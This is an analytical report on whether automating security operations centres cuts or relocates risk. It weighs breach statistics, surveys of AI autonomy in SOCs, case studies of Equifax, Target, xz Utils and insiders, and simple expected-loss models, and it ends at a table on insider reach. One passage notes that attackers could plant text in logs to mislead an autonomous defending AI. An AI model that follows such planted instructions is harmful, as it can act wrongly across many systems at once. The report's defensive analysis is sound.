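# Does taking humans out of security operations reduce risk or relocate it?

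## What security operations are and what taking people out means

Security operations are the daily work of defending an organisation's computer systems: finding and patching software flaws, sorting alerts, containing intrusions and managing who has access to what. In larger organisations, much of this falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools used to watch for attacks and respond to them. Software has done parts of the job for decades. Software that also makes the decisions is newer, and some organisations now let it act without human approval. Whether that makes them safer depends a good deal on what people were doing before.

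### One intrusion, five kinds of work

In an invented but ordinary case, a clerk in a manufacturer's accounts department receives an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. It is phishing, a message written to trick its reader into opening a file or giving up a password. The clerk opens the attachment, which exploits a flaw in the company's document reader and installs a small program. The program copies the passwords saved on the computer and sends them to a server abroad.

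Monitoring software on the computer matches that connection against a rule and raises an alert. This doesn't require a person, though people often raise the alarm too. In a survey by SANS, an American institute that trains security staff, 86% of respondents said that alerts from computers and other devices trigger a response from their SOC, and 77% said the same of user reports (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*).

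A first-line analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether it is a real threat or can be closed. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work based on the experience of two of its researchers, who spent about fourteen months as analysts in a university's SOC. The analyst looks up the outside address in services that rate whether addresses are malicious, then searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it. The analyst uses a third system to match that machine's temporary network address to a device, and a fourth to match the device to a person. Analysts spend most of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it judging the alerts.

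Our analyst decides that the threat is real and escalates it to a second-line analyst, who cuts the clerk's computer off from the network and blocks the server's address. Actions like these, which limit an intrusion, are called containment. More senior analysts search the company's other machines for the same traces. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, add a fourth tier above these, which deals with policy, regulators and the largest decisions in a crisis.

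The flaw in the document reader is still there. Somebody has to find such flaws, whether one of the maker's engineers, an outside researcher, or a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems and report the weak points. System administrators then install the maker's patch on every computer, but may delay because a faulty patch can stop the factory. Finally, an administrator resets the clerk's passwords, closes any open sessions and checks what the account could reach. This administrator has more power over the company's systems than anyone else in the story.

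The five kinds of security operations work are finding flaws, patching, triage, containment and managing access. A company could automate all five and still have a clerk opening invoices. When Verizon, the American telecoms company, counts breaches with a "human element", the label covers a deceived clerk as well as a careless administrator, so the count isn't limited to people who work in security operations.

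### Automation, autonomy and the degrees between

An automated system carries out steps that people chose, while an autonomous system chooses the steps itself. A rule that blocks any address on a list of known malicious servers is automation, even if nobody approves each block. A system that reads the alert, decides which logs to search, concludes that an attacker has a clerk's password and resets it is autonomous. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) takes the distinction from robotics, where a welding arm that repeats one weld thousands of times is automated, and a robot that adapts to situations its designers never programmed is autonomous. An engineer can read a fixed rule and foresee most of its mistakes. An autonomous system can handle a case nobody planned for, but it can also take an action nobody considered.

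How much say a person keeps is a separate matter of degree. The table uses the five levels that Mohsin and colleagues adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. Its last column comes from Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries. The research firm AimPoint Group ran the survey in October and November 2025 for Darktrace, which sells AI security tools.

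| Degree | What the machine does | Example | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Plays no part in decisions | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks addresses by hand | 2% |
| Suggestion | Scores alerts, recommends actions | An analyst resets a password on the system's advice | 13% |
| Approval | Prepares an action and waits | An analyst confirms before the system isolates a critical server | 70% |
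| Supervision | Acts on defined tasks, calls a person for exceptions | The system removes phishing emails and isolates computers; analysts review periodically | 14%, together with the row below |
| Full automation | Runs the whole response | The system contains ransomware and starts recovery; people audit later | (see above) |

An action is fully automated when the system decides and acts without a person's prior approval. By that test, removing emails under supervision is already fully automated, and the last two rows differ mainly in how closely people watch the system. The degree of automation therefore describes an action more than a product, since one SOC can let a machine block addresses without approval but require approval before it acts on a server.

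Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for how much autonomy (A) to grant a task:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the staff's trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. If both weights are 0.5, C is 0.8 and R is 0.9, then trust of 0.5 gives an A of about 0.58, which falls in the band for approval. Raising trust to 0.9 lifts A to about 0.92, in the band for full automation, although the task is just as dangerous. In the model, trust rises with how well the system explains itself and how well it has performed, and falls with uncertainty. There is no separate term for how easily an attacker could fool the system. A manager who follows the formula would therefore give the system more autonomy after a quiet year, whether the quiet came from good defence or a lack of attacks.

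The tool that Banstola and colleagues built shows what a person adds at the suggestion level. It gathered the evidence for an alert and drafted a report, but it could only read data, so a bad run could only waste an investigation. Over 108 tickets, analysts kept some or all of its text in 91%, its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. In the other 34 tickets they deleted the action, twice because somebody had already taken it. Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the tool lacked. The tool rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same pattern, a kind of network tunnel that students at a university often set up, which the tool could not learn from any system it could query. The analysts had seen the tool's drafts and nobody checked their verdicts independently, so the figures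 measure disagreement, not error. A version able to carry out its own advice would have acted against the analyst's wish to do nothing in roughly three out of ten tickets.

Labels are a poor guide to how far people have been taken out of a system. Mayoral-Vilches uses a six-level scale for systems that attack software to test it, from Level 0, with no tools, to Level 5, where the system plans, scans, exploits and fixes in all conditions with nobody involved. The paper's main example is XBOW, an AI penetration tester that topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. XBOW's maker advertised it as fully autonomous and needing no human input, but the maker's security team reviewed the reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches counts any point where a person can veto the output as a human part of the system.

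This argument calls for some caution because Mayoral-Vilches develops a competing system, and because XBOW's team did the review to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, which makes it evidence about a rule as much as about what the machine could do alone. Even so, *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) still places current systems at Levels 3 to 4, with a person reviewing findings before submission. If people checked the output behind a product's published results, those results reflect the product and its checkers together. A company that installs the product and trusts the label may be running a setup that nobody has measured.

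### How common each degree is in 2026

In Darktrace's survey, 70% of respondents worked at the approval level, and 14% said that AI in their SOC could act independently, including taking some remediation actions. Among chief information security officers, 18% chose the latter option, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the tools. Darktrace suspects that the executives overestimate how independently the AI can act. Of all respondents, 74% said they were limiting autonomy until the systems could better explain their output.

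SANS's figure is lower. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% of 536 respondents use AI in security, and 7% of those users call their deployment fully autonomous, with very little oversight. That is about 5% of the whole sample, which included only organisations that already use AI or plan to. In the same survey, 39% use AI for automated incident response, so many teams automate some responses without considering their whole deployment autonomous. AI use can also be very light. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow.

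Companies that sell AI analysts tend to publish higher numbers, partly because they ask different questions. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 39% used AI for autonomous investigations, though an investigation produces a finding and may not lead to action. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, about agentic AI, meaning software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. In that survey, 25% of security teams used agentic AI for defence, 20% were piloting it, 35% were considering it and 20% had no plans to use it. Another vendor, Strike48, polled 100 security chiefs for its *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) and found that 84% agreed agents should do first-line SOC work and 22% were ready to automate it fully.

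The pattern is similar outside the SOC. The Paypers reports on a survey about AI agents of all kinds by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that 13% of organisations ran them fully autonomously and 53% let them act alone only on low-risk tasks. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) found that 90% of companies wanted autonomous IT operations within two years and 77% were hesitant to let AI make an operational decision without approval.

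Between one in twenty and one in seven security teams seem to let AI take at least some actions without human approval. The upper figure is a year old and has probably risen. Neither figure counts older, rule-based automation, such as mail filters that delete messages without asking anyone.

### Reducing risk and relocating it

Risk here means expected harm, which is the probability of each thing that could go wrong multiplied by the loss it would cause, all added together. Taking people out reduces risk if that total falls. It relocates risk if harm that used to come through staff now comes through the machine, its suppliers or the few people who still control it. Harm through staff includes both the harm they cause and the harm they fail to stop, such as an attack missed because nobody opened the alert.

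Taking people out of security operations can reduce risk and relocate it at the same time. Suppose a company expects to lose $1 million a year through its security staff, and it hands most of their work to a machine. Expected loss through staff falls to $200,000. The company now also expects to lose $300,000 through the machine's mistakes and attackers who manipulate it, $150,000 through failures at its supplier, and $50,000 through misuse by the remaining administrators. The total is $700,000, so risk has fallen by $300,000, but $500,000 of what remains comes from new sources. If mistakes and manipulation of the machine had instead cost $600,000, the total would still be $1 million, and the company would have relocated its risk without reducing it.

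The average loss can stay the same even when the size and frequency of losses change. Small mistakes that cost a steady $1 million a year have the same expected yearly cost as a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million, but only the $100 million loss is likely to close the company.

Taking people out also changes an organisation's attack surface, the set of all points at which an attacker could try to get in or exert influence. Replacing an analyst with a machine removes a person whom an attacker could deceive, bribe or exhaust, but it lets an attacker target the data the machine reads, the account it acts through, the process that trained it and the company that updates it.

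The case for taking people out is mostly about volume and speed. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that enterprises face 3,000 or more alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated; in the Dropzone AI survey the share was 55%. Having a machine investigate those alerts may be better than ignoring them, even if it makes some mistakes. Not every organisation faces that volume, though, and Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, puts the median at roughly 100 alerts a day. Attackers' speed is a stronger argument. Bromiley, who also responds to incidents, described an intruder in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* who went from exploring the network to moving between machines within minutes, a stage that normally gives defenders time to catch up. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous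 AI Defense*, draws the advocates' conclusion that defenders should also detect and repair at machine speed, which they can't do if they have to wait for a person's approval.

Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* describes how removing human approval can make an AI's mistakes more harmful. When a person approves each action, a false conclusion by the AI wastes an analyst's time. Without that approval, the same conclusion can trigger harmful actions on hundreds or thousands of computers at once, whereas people usually make mistakes one at a time. An attacker may also be able to cause the false conclusion by planting text in a log that the system reads. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical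 SOC work.

Each case describes one part of the total risk. Weighing them requires knowing how much harm people cause, how much of it comes from security staff and other insiders rather than, say, clerks handling invoices, and how well machines find and fix flaws, triage alerts and contain intrusions. Any gain must then be set against new losses: attackers manipulating the defending system while it runs, agents causing incidents without an attacker's involvement, tampering with a model's training or updates, and many defences failing on the same day because they rely on the same model. An organisation needs all of this information before it can sensibly choose which decisions a person should keep, perhaps by authorising a set of reversible actions in advance (an action envelope), and compare the total risk before and after.

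## Counting the breaches that people cause

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* reports a "human element" in 62% of data breaches, the figure most often quoted for the harm people do. Nearly a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers, send in cases for this annual report. The 2026 edition covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 breaches at organisations in 145 countries. Verizon counts a breach only if it can confirm that data reached someone who had no right to it, so an attack that merely takes a website offline doesn't qualify.

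### What the 62% includes

A breach has a human element if somebody made an error or fell for a deception, according to Help Net Security's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024). The most useful breakdown dates from the previous year's edition, and DomainTools, a threat intelligence company, reproduces it:

| Part of the human element | Share of breaches, 2025 edition | Example |
|---|---|---|
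| Credential abuse | 32% | An attacker logs in with an employee's stolen password |
| Social actions | 23% | An employee believes a phishing email |
| Errors | 14% | A hospital posts records to the wrong patient |
| Malware interaction | 7% | An employee opens an infected file |

The four shares add up to 76%, although about 60% of breaches that year involved the human element, because many breaches fall into more than one category. The breach in which the clerk opened the fake invoice could count in three of the four.

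The label leaves out people who do harm on purpose. Verizon counted malicious insiders until 2023, but dropped them in its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) because it wanted a number that staff training could influence. Deliberate misuse of access accounts for about 3% of breaches in the 2026 edition.

The label also leaves out most breaches caused by late patching, and this omission matters more here. Verizon works out how attackers first got in only for breaches with no recorded error or misuse. If an attacker exploits a flaw that an administrator should have patched a year ago, Verizon normally records an exploited flaw, not an error. The breach counts toward the 62% only if something else about it qualifies, such as the intruder later using an employee's password.

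The headline figure rose only from 60% to 62% in a year, a change Verizon thinks too small to analyse. It ranges from 45% at small and medium-sized businesses to 69% in public administration, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026). Changes in the smaller categories need careful interpretation. The number of breaches that consist mainly of an employee's mistake rose from roughly 1,500 to 1,750 in a year, but their share of the total fell from 12% to 8% because the sample grew. The previous edition covered 12,195 breaches, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), and the increase came partly from Verizon collecting more data in bulk on ransomware and extortion campaigns.

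### The "95% of breaches are human error" claim

Sales material and conference talks cite a higher figure, that human error causes 95% of breaches. It appears to come from IBM's 2014 *Cyber Security Intelligence Index*, in which IBM wrote that human error had contributed to over 95% of the incidents its security services had investigated. The World Economic Forum repeated a version of it in its *Global Risks Report 2022*, applying it to cybersecurity problems in general.

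IBM's original claim was narrower. It covered the clients of one company, counted incidents as well as breaches, and called error a contributing factor, not the cause. IBM also defined error very broadly, including poor patching, misconfigured systems, weak passwords and lost laptops. The most common example was an employee opening an infected attachment or an unsafe link.

Verizon's figures never reach 95%. The highest in recent editions is 85%, which the SANS Institute (2021) reported for 2021, when the label still included deliberate misuse. If "human error" means what Verizon records as an error, the share is 14% in the 2025 breakdown.

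Counting every exploited flaw as a human error too brings the figure close to 95%. Breaches that began with an exploited flaw make up about 28% of the 2026 total, so adding them to the 62% gives at most 90%, and less if the two groups overlap. On that definition almost any breach is human error, since somebody wrote the faulty software and somebody else failed to replace it. The number then can't help anyone decide which people to take out of the process, because a clerk, a programmer at a supplier and an analyst on the night shift all count the same.

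### What security staff contribute

Most of the people behind the 62% are ordinary employees, who will remain after a company automates its SOC. Among insiders whose role Verizon knew, 75% were ordinary users and 19% were system administrators. Insiders caused 12% of all breaches, so administrators would account for roughly 2%. That figure is rough because it rests on 1,000 cases, includes some deliberate harm, and uses administrators as a stand-in for security staff.

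However, two per cent would be a very low estimate of what security staff contribute to breaches, because it includes only the harm they do directly. Most of their contribution comes from things they didn't do or did late.

Misconfiguration, such as putting a database on the internet without access controls, is the one kind of staff failure that Verizon does count as an error. It ranks among the three most common errors, along with sending data to the wrong recipient and losing a device. Developers, administrators and ordinary users make the most errors, and the first two can expose far more data with one mistake. In one set of cloud data that Verizon analysed, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on rented cloud infrastructure without multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that makes a stolen password much less useful.

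The figures for how attackers get in reflect late patching. In the 2026 edition, exploited flaws became the most common way in, at 31% of breaches that didn't involve error or misuse, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to talk the victim into helping, often by phone. Under the old method, credential abuse would have been 16%. Attackers still used stolen passwords at some stage in 39% of these breaches, including some where they got in another way.

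Meanwhile, organisations are falling behind on fixing the most important flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the catalogued flaws in their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

The workload grew, so this was not necessarily negligence. The median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to fix, up from 11. One of Verizon's partners recorded 527 million instances of such flaws in 2025, almost eight times as many as in 2022, from a similar number of organisations. Staff fixed about 64 million instances before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024, but still fell further behind.

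After seven days, between 60% and 70% of instances remain open, whatever the year and however well organised the company. Verizon speculates that this may be a natural speed limit on patching. Automation should help a lot if patches wait because administrators are busy, but it can't speed up a patch that is waiting because nobody may restart the production line until Sunday. A company should check its own patching records for the cause of delays before it buys anything.

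Verizon's data has no category for real alerts that an analyst closed as harmless or that nobody opened. The best evidence on these failures comes from official inquiries into individual breaches.

### Equifax, 2017

In 2017, attackers stole personal data on about 148 million people from Equifax, an American credit reporting company. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee investigated for 14 months, reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents, and concluded that the breach was "entirely preventable" (House Oversight Committee, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, 2018).

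The attackers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software that Equifax used in a public-facing website for consumers. The foundation behind Struts released a patch in March 2017, two months before the attackers began taking data, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). Equifax left the flaw open for 145 days. If it had matched the 43-day median of 2025, which Verizon considers poor, it would have fixed the flaw a few weeks before the attackers arrived.

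Nobody at Equifax saw the data leave because the device that should have inspected the traffic had been inactive for 19 months, after its digital certificate expired. Staff noticed the intrusion only after they renewed the certificate on 29 July 2017, according to TechTarget. Tech Monitor's *Equifax Security Failures* reports that the company had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

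A system that installed the patch without waiting for anybody could have prevented the breach, and one that renewed certificates could have shortened it by weeks. But an automated analyst that relied on the failed device would have seen no more than the human analysts did, and it might well have reported that nothing was wrong.

Equifax blamed a single technician for the missing patch, but the House staff rejected that explanation and pointed to unclear lines of authority. Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* describes this as a gap between the people who set IT policy and those who ran the systems. Equifax had known about its patching problems since an internal audit in 2015. If a company can't say who is responsible for patching a server, it will also struggle to say who should connect that server to an automated patching system.

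### Target, 2013

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with contact details for up to 70 million customers. The main official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details rest on unnamed sources.

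Attackers sent infected emails to a refrigeration contractor and apparently stole the password it used for Target's billing system. By 30 November they had malware on most of Target's tills, and that day they installed more malware to send the card data out. Target's FireEye detection software raised urgent alerts with each installation, but the security team didn't act on them. The data started to leave on 2 December, and Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice ten days later.

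FireEye's product could delete malware automatically, without the team, but Target had turned that function off. Had it been on, the software would have had about two days to act between the first alert and the first theft. It might only have delayed the attackers, who controlled other machines and installed newer versions of their malware within days.

Turning the function off was normal at the time. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) cites two security experts who said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the software wrongly flagged harmless data and could stop a company's email and web traffic. The Senate staff also thought it possible that Target's analysts had dismissed the alert as a false positive, if the system gave frequent alarms. The alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary". The Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data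 breach warnings, Senate report says* reports testimony by Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, that some of the intruders' activity had reached the SOC and that security officials had evaluated it. So at least part of the failure was a wrong judgement rather than an unread alert. More staff might not have prevented that, and a machine that judges alerts equally badly would not have either.

### Dividing up 100 breaches

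The table below gives a rough estimate of how much automation could do about 100 typical breaches from Verizon's 2026 data. The 31% for exploited flaws applies only to breaches without error or misuse, so it becomes 28 out of 100 here, and the shares for the other ways in shrink similarly.

| How the breach began | Number | Could prevent | Could shorten | Would not touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 28 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
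| Phishing | 14 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Pretexting | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Credential abuse | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Other or unknown | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Employee error | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Deliberate misuse | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **16** | **50** | **34** |

The numbers in the second column come from Verizon, and the rest depend on these assumptions:

- Attackers used 29% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue before anybody had disclosed them. Applying that share to breaches leaves 20 of the 28 that a patch could have stopped, and automation gets there in time for half of them. The other half involve systems that break when patched, or that nobody knew about.
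- Automated checks prevent a quarter of credential abuse, by resetting leaked passwords and enforcing multi-factor authentication, and about a third of errors, mainly misconfigurations.
- Automation prevents no phishing, because these messages had already got past the victims' email filters.
- Of the intrusions that remain, a third happen on a supplier's systems or finish too quickly for containment to matter. Automated containment could shorten the other two thirds. This is the weakest assumption. Verizon found third parties involved in 48% of breaches, but that includes flaws in software the victim had bought and ran itself.

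The result depends most on how many flaws automation patches in time. It could prevent 26 breaches if it patched all 20 flaws, but 11 if it patched only five. Even so, the table suggests that most of the benefit would come from shortening breaches. A breach count won't show that benefit, because Verizon counts a breach as soon as any data gets out, whether the intruder stayed for an hour or 76 days. To know whether automation helped, a company would also need to record how long intruders stayed and what they took.

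Only six of the 16 preventable breaches began with credential abuse or an employee's error, which Verizon counts under the human element. The other ten began with unpatched flaws. Most of the breaches that automating security operations would prevent therefore fall outside the 62% that people cite in its favour.

All of this concerns breaches that automation could remove. The table says nothing about the breaches it might add.

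### Breach counts leave out the rescues

In an appendix to Verizon's 2026 report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that a case enters the dataset only if an attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, and the details reached one of Verizon's contributors. Because blocked attacks are left out, a company can learn from the data how defences fail, but not how often they work.

A review of past breaches can't show whether a machine would do better than people, because it leaves out the attacks that people stopped. Suppose a company faces 1,000 intrusion attempts a year, and its analysts stop 990 and miss ten, which become breaches. A vendor tests its product on those ten, and it catches them all. But if the product would have missed 20 of the 990 that the analysts stopped, the company would have twice as many breaches after replacing its analysts with it.

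Some of the attacks that people stop do become well known. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression library found in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending about two years winning the trust of the project's maintainer. The compromised software had passed through the build systems and tests of several Linux distributions and reached their trial versions, though few of their stable ones. Freund published his findings on 29 March, and the distributors withdrew the affected versions.

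No breach dataset contains the breaches that Freund's discovery prevented. The case is weak evidence that people are good at finding backdoors, since nobody knows how many others they have missed. A machine told to investigate every unexplained delay might also have found this one. Freund wasn't working in security operations, so automating a SOC wouldn't have removed him. The case does show that someone who knows how a system normally behaves can raise a useful alarm while looking for something else. Organisations lose some of that knowledge when nobody handles the systems any more.

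Ordinary employees raise alarms more routinely. In simulated phishing campaigns, 20% of people recognised and reported the message, according to Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024). Verizon's 2026 report gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated phishing emails. The figures come from different years and from exercises, so they are only roughly comparable, but at these rates a message to 1,000 employees would produce 14 clicks and 200 reports. If each of ten recipients independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One report can be enough for the SOC to delete the message from every inbox. If it does so in time, there is no breach to count, but if it is too slow, one employee's click can add a breach to the 62%.

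A company that wants a fair comparison has to record what people catch as well as the breaches they cause. It has to start several months before it automates, because once its analysts have gone it can't find out what they would have caught. It needs to record which intrusions the analysts stopped, which ones employees first reported, and which hunches turned out to be right. The company can then test the automated system on those cases as well as on its past breaches.

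## Insiders, and what automation does to their reach

Freund caught the xz backdoor because he knew how his machine normally behaved. An employee who means to do harm also knows how the systems normally behave, and has a working password. An insider is anyone whose legitimate access leads to harm, whether or not they intend it, and most don't.

A malicious insider steals or destroys on purpose. A careless one sends a file to the wrong address or ignores a rule to save time. An impersonated insider is an outsider using somebody else's access, usually through a stolen password. Occasionally the impostor is an employee hired under a stolen identity. Verizon describes North Korean IT workers who got remote jobs this way and worked through laptops that accomplices hosted in the right region. It estimates that they used about 15,000 identities, three to five per worker, which would put the number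 of workers in the low thousands. Most seem to have wanted the salary, and some were among their employers' best new recruits.

### How often insiders cause breaches

People inside the organisation played a part in 12% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, down from 18% a year earlier. The drop probably reflects the extra ransomware and extortion cases in the larger sample, which are mostly the work of outsiders, rather than progress. The number of breaches involving insiders rose from about 2,200 to 2,700.

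Deliberate misuse of access accounts for 766 of these breaches. Its share of all breaches has more than halved since the 2024 edition, when it was nearly 8%, but Verizon attributes some of the fall to changes in who contributes cases and how well they detect malicious colleagues. Convenience was the motive in 60% of cases. A typical example is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. If those shares hold for all 766, hostile insiders caused at most about 310 breaches, or 1.4% of the total.

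The true share could well be higher, because an insider's theft can look like ordinary work. Verizon also classes former employees as external actors, so an engineer who takes a key, resigns and then uses it may not be counted as an insider.

### What insiders cost

The usual estimate of the cost of insider risk is $19.5 million a year per organisation. It comes from Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a study of 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the study. The table shows the study's cost breakdown, as reported in Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, alongside Verizon's counts.

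| Type of insider | Share of breaches (Verizon) | Yearly cost per organisation (Ponemon) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 3%, including misuse for convenience | $4.7 million |
| Careless | 8%, counting only errors | $10.3 million |
| Impersonated | Counted as external | $4.5 million |

The study included only organisations that had suffered at least one material insider incident in the past year, so $19.5 million is an average among victims, not what a typical company should expect to lose. The costs are also largely the victims' own estimates, because much of the loss is staff time and disruption, which are not invoiced.

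Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The 7,490 incidents average 21 per organisation, whereas DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) gives 25. Carrier Management (2026) quotes IBM's estimate of $4.92 million for a single malicious insider incident, which is more than Ponemon's annual figure for all such incidents. The two estimates probably measure different things, since IBM's covers only data breaches. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) also claims that organisations spend 19% of their IT budget on managing insider risk, which would exceed many companies' entire security budget.

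According to the same page, insider-risk programmes avoided seven incidents and saved $8.2 million. DTEX sells such programmes, and companies that run them probably differ from others in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the programmes caused the saving. Verizon based its 2026 Breach Impact Study on insurance claims, which are a better source because insurers have a reason to check losses, although claims omit whatever the policy doesn't cover. The safest conclusion from Ponemon's study is that carelessness costs victims more in total than malice does.

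### When the insider runs the systems

Edward Snowden was a contract system administrator at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The NSA responded with an early version of the policy this report examines. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced that the agency would eliminate about 90% of its system administrators and automate much of their work, as Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013) reported. In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013), the security technologist Bruce Schneier doubted that this was possible and argued that computer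 systems need trusted people to administer them.

Three years later, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the NSA had not reduced its number of privileged users, the people with more access than ordinary work requires. The agency didn't know how many it had before the leak, because it had tracked them by hand in a spreadsheet it no longer possessed. It removed some users' access, made them reapply, and reported the resulting count as a reduction, but the number then rose steadily. The audit shows that an organisation can announce a 90% cut without knowing its starting number. It isn't enough to tell how much administrative work the NSA automated, because the figures are redacted and privileged users are a wider group than system administrators.

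Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, with administrative access to the company's cloud servers. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, he downloaded gigabytes of confidential data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. He altered the log retention settings and changed session names so that colleagues would appear responsible. The company put him on the team investigating the breach and repairing the damage. In January 2021, he sent it an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million.

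Ubiquiti refused to pay. After the FBI searched his home, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that an outsider had taken over the company's cloud accounts. The share price fell about 20%, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value. The Justice Department doesn't name the company, but SecurityWeek identifies it as Ubiquiti.

An automated investigator would have had no motive to hide Sharp's crime. But it would have relied on logs that he had already changed, and an administrator with his access might have been able to change the investigator's settings too. A much simpler automated alarm, sent to several people whenever anyone changed log retention, might have exposed him in December.

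The engineer who stole user data from Coupang, South Korea's leading online retailer, had been in charge of developing one of its automated controls, the backup authentication system, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea publishes investigation results into Coupang data breach*. Such systems use a secret signing key to stamp an electronic pass showing that a user has logged in, and servers admit anybody whose pass has a valid stamp. The engineer stole a key, forged passes and obtained the names and email addresses of 33.67 million users, The Asia Business Daily reports. Coupang's rules required staff to keep the keys inside a management system, but government investigators found that current developers had stored some on their laptops, according to The Korea Times (2026).

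The theft went unnoticed for months, and the regulator fined Coupang a record $409 million in June 2026, according to Fortune's *South Korea fines Coupang record 409 million for data breach* (2026). Staff could not sensibly have approved each customer's login by hand, so some automation was unavoidable. But automation let one person with the key open tens of millions of accounts, far more than a clerk checking passes at a door could have.

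### Fewer people, each with more reach

Automating security operations reduces the number of people who need standing access, the permanent right to log in and change things. An administrator who no longer patches servers doesn't need the password to them. That removes an opportunity for theft and carelessness and leaves fewer accounts for an outsider to take over. However, the automated system now has that access, and its controllers, the people who configure, update or instruct it, can reach everything it reaches.

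Suppose a company has 20 administrators, each responsible for a different 5% of its systems, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of committing a malicious act that damages all the systems they can reach. The 0.5% is only an assumption. Verizon knew the insider's job in just 89 cases of deliberate misuse, so nobody has a good figure for administrators. The chance of at least one act in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. The expected damage is the number of people multiplied by the chance and the reach of each:

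20 × 0.5% × 5% = 0.5% of systems per year

Now the company automates the work and keeps three controllers, each with the same 0.5% annual chance of a malicious act but able to reach every system. The chance of at least one act falls to about 1.5%, roughly a sixth of what it was. However, the expected damage triples to 3 × 0.5% × 100%, or 1.5% of systems per year.

The result depends heavily on how far the administrators could reach beforehand:

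| Arrangement | Chance of at least one act | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 administrators, each reaching 5% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 administrators, each reaching 15% | 9.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 administrators, each reaching everything | 9.5% | About 10% |
| 3 controllers, each reaching everything | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 controllers, each reaching a third | 1.5% | 0.5% |

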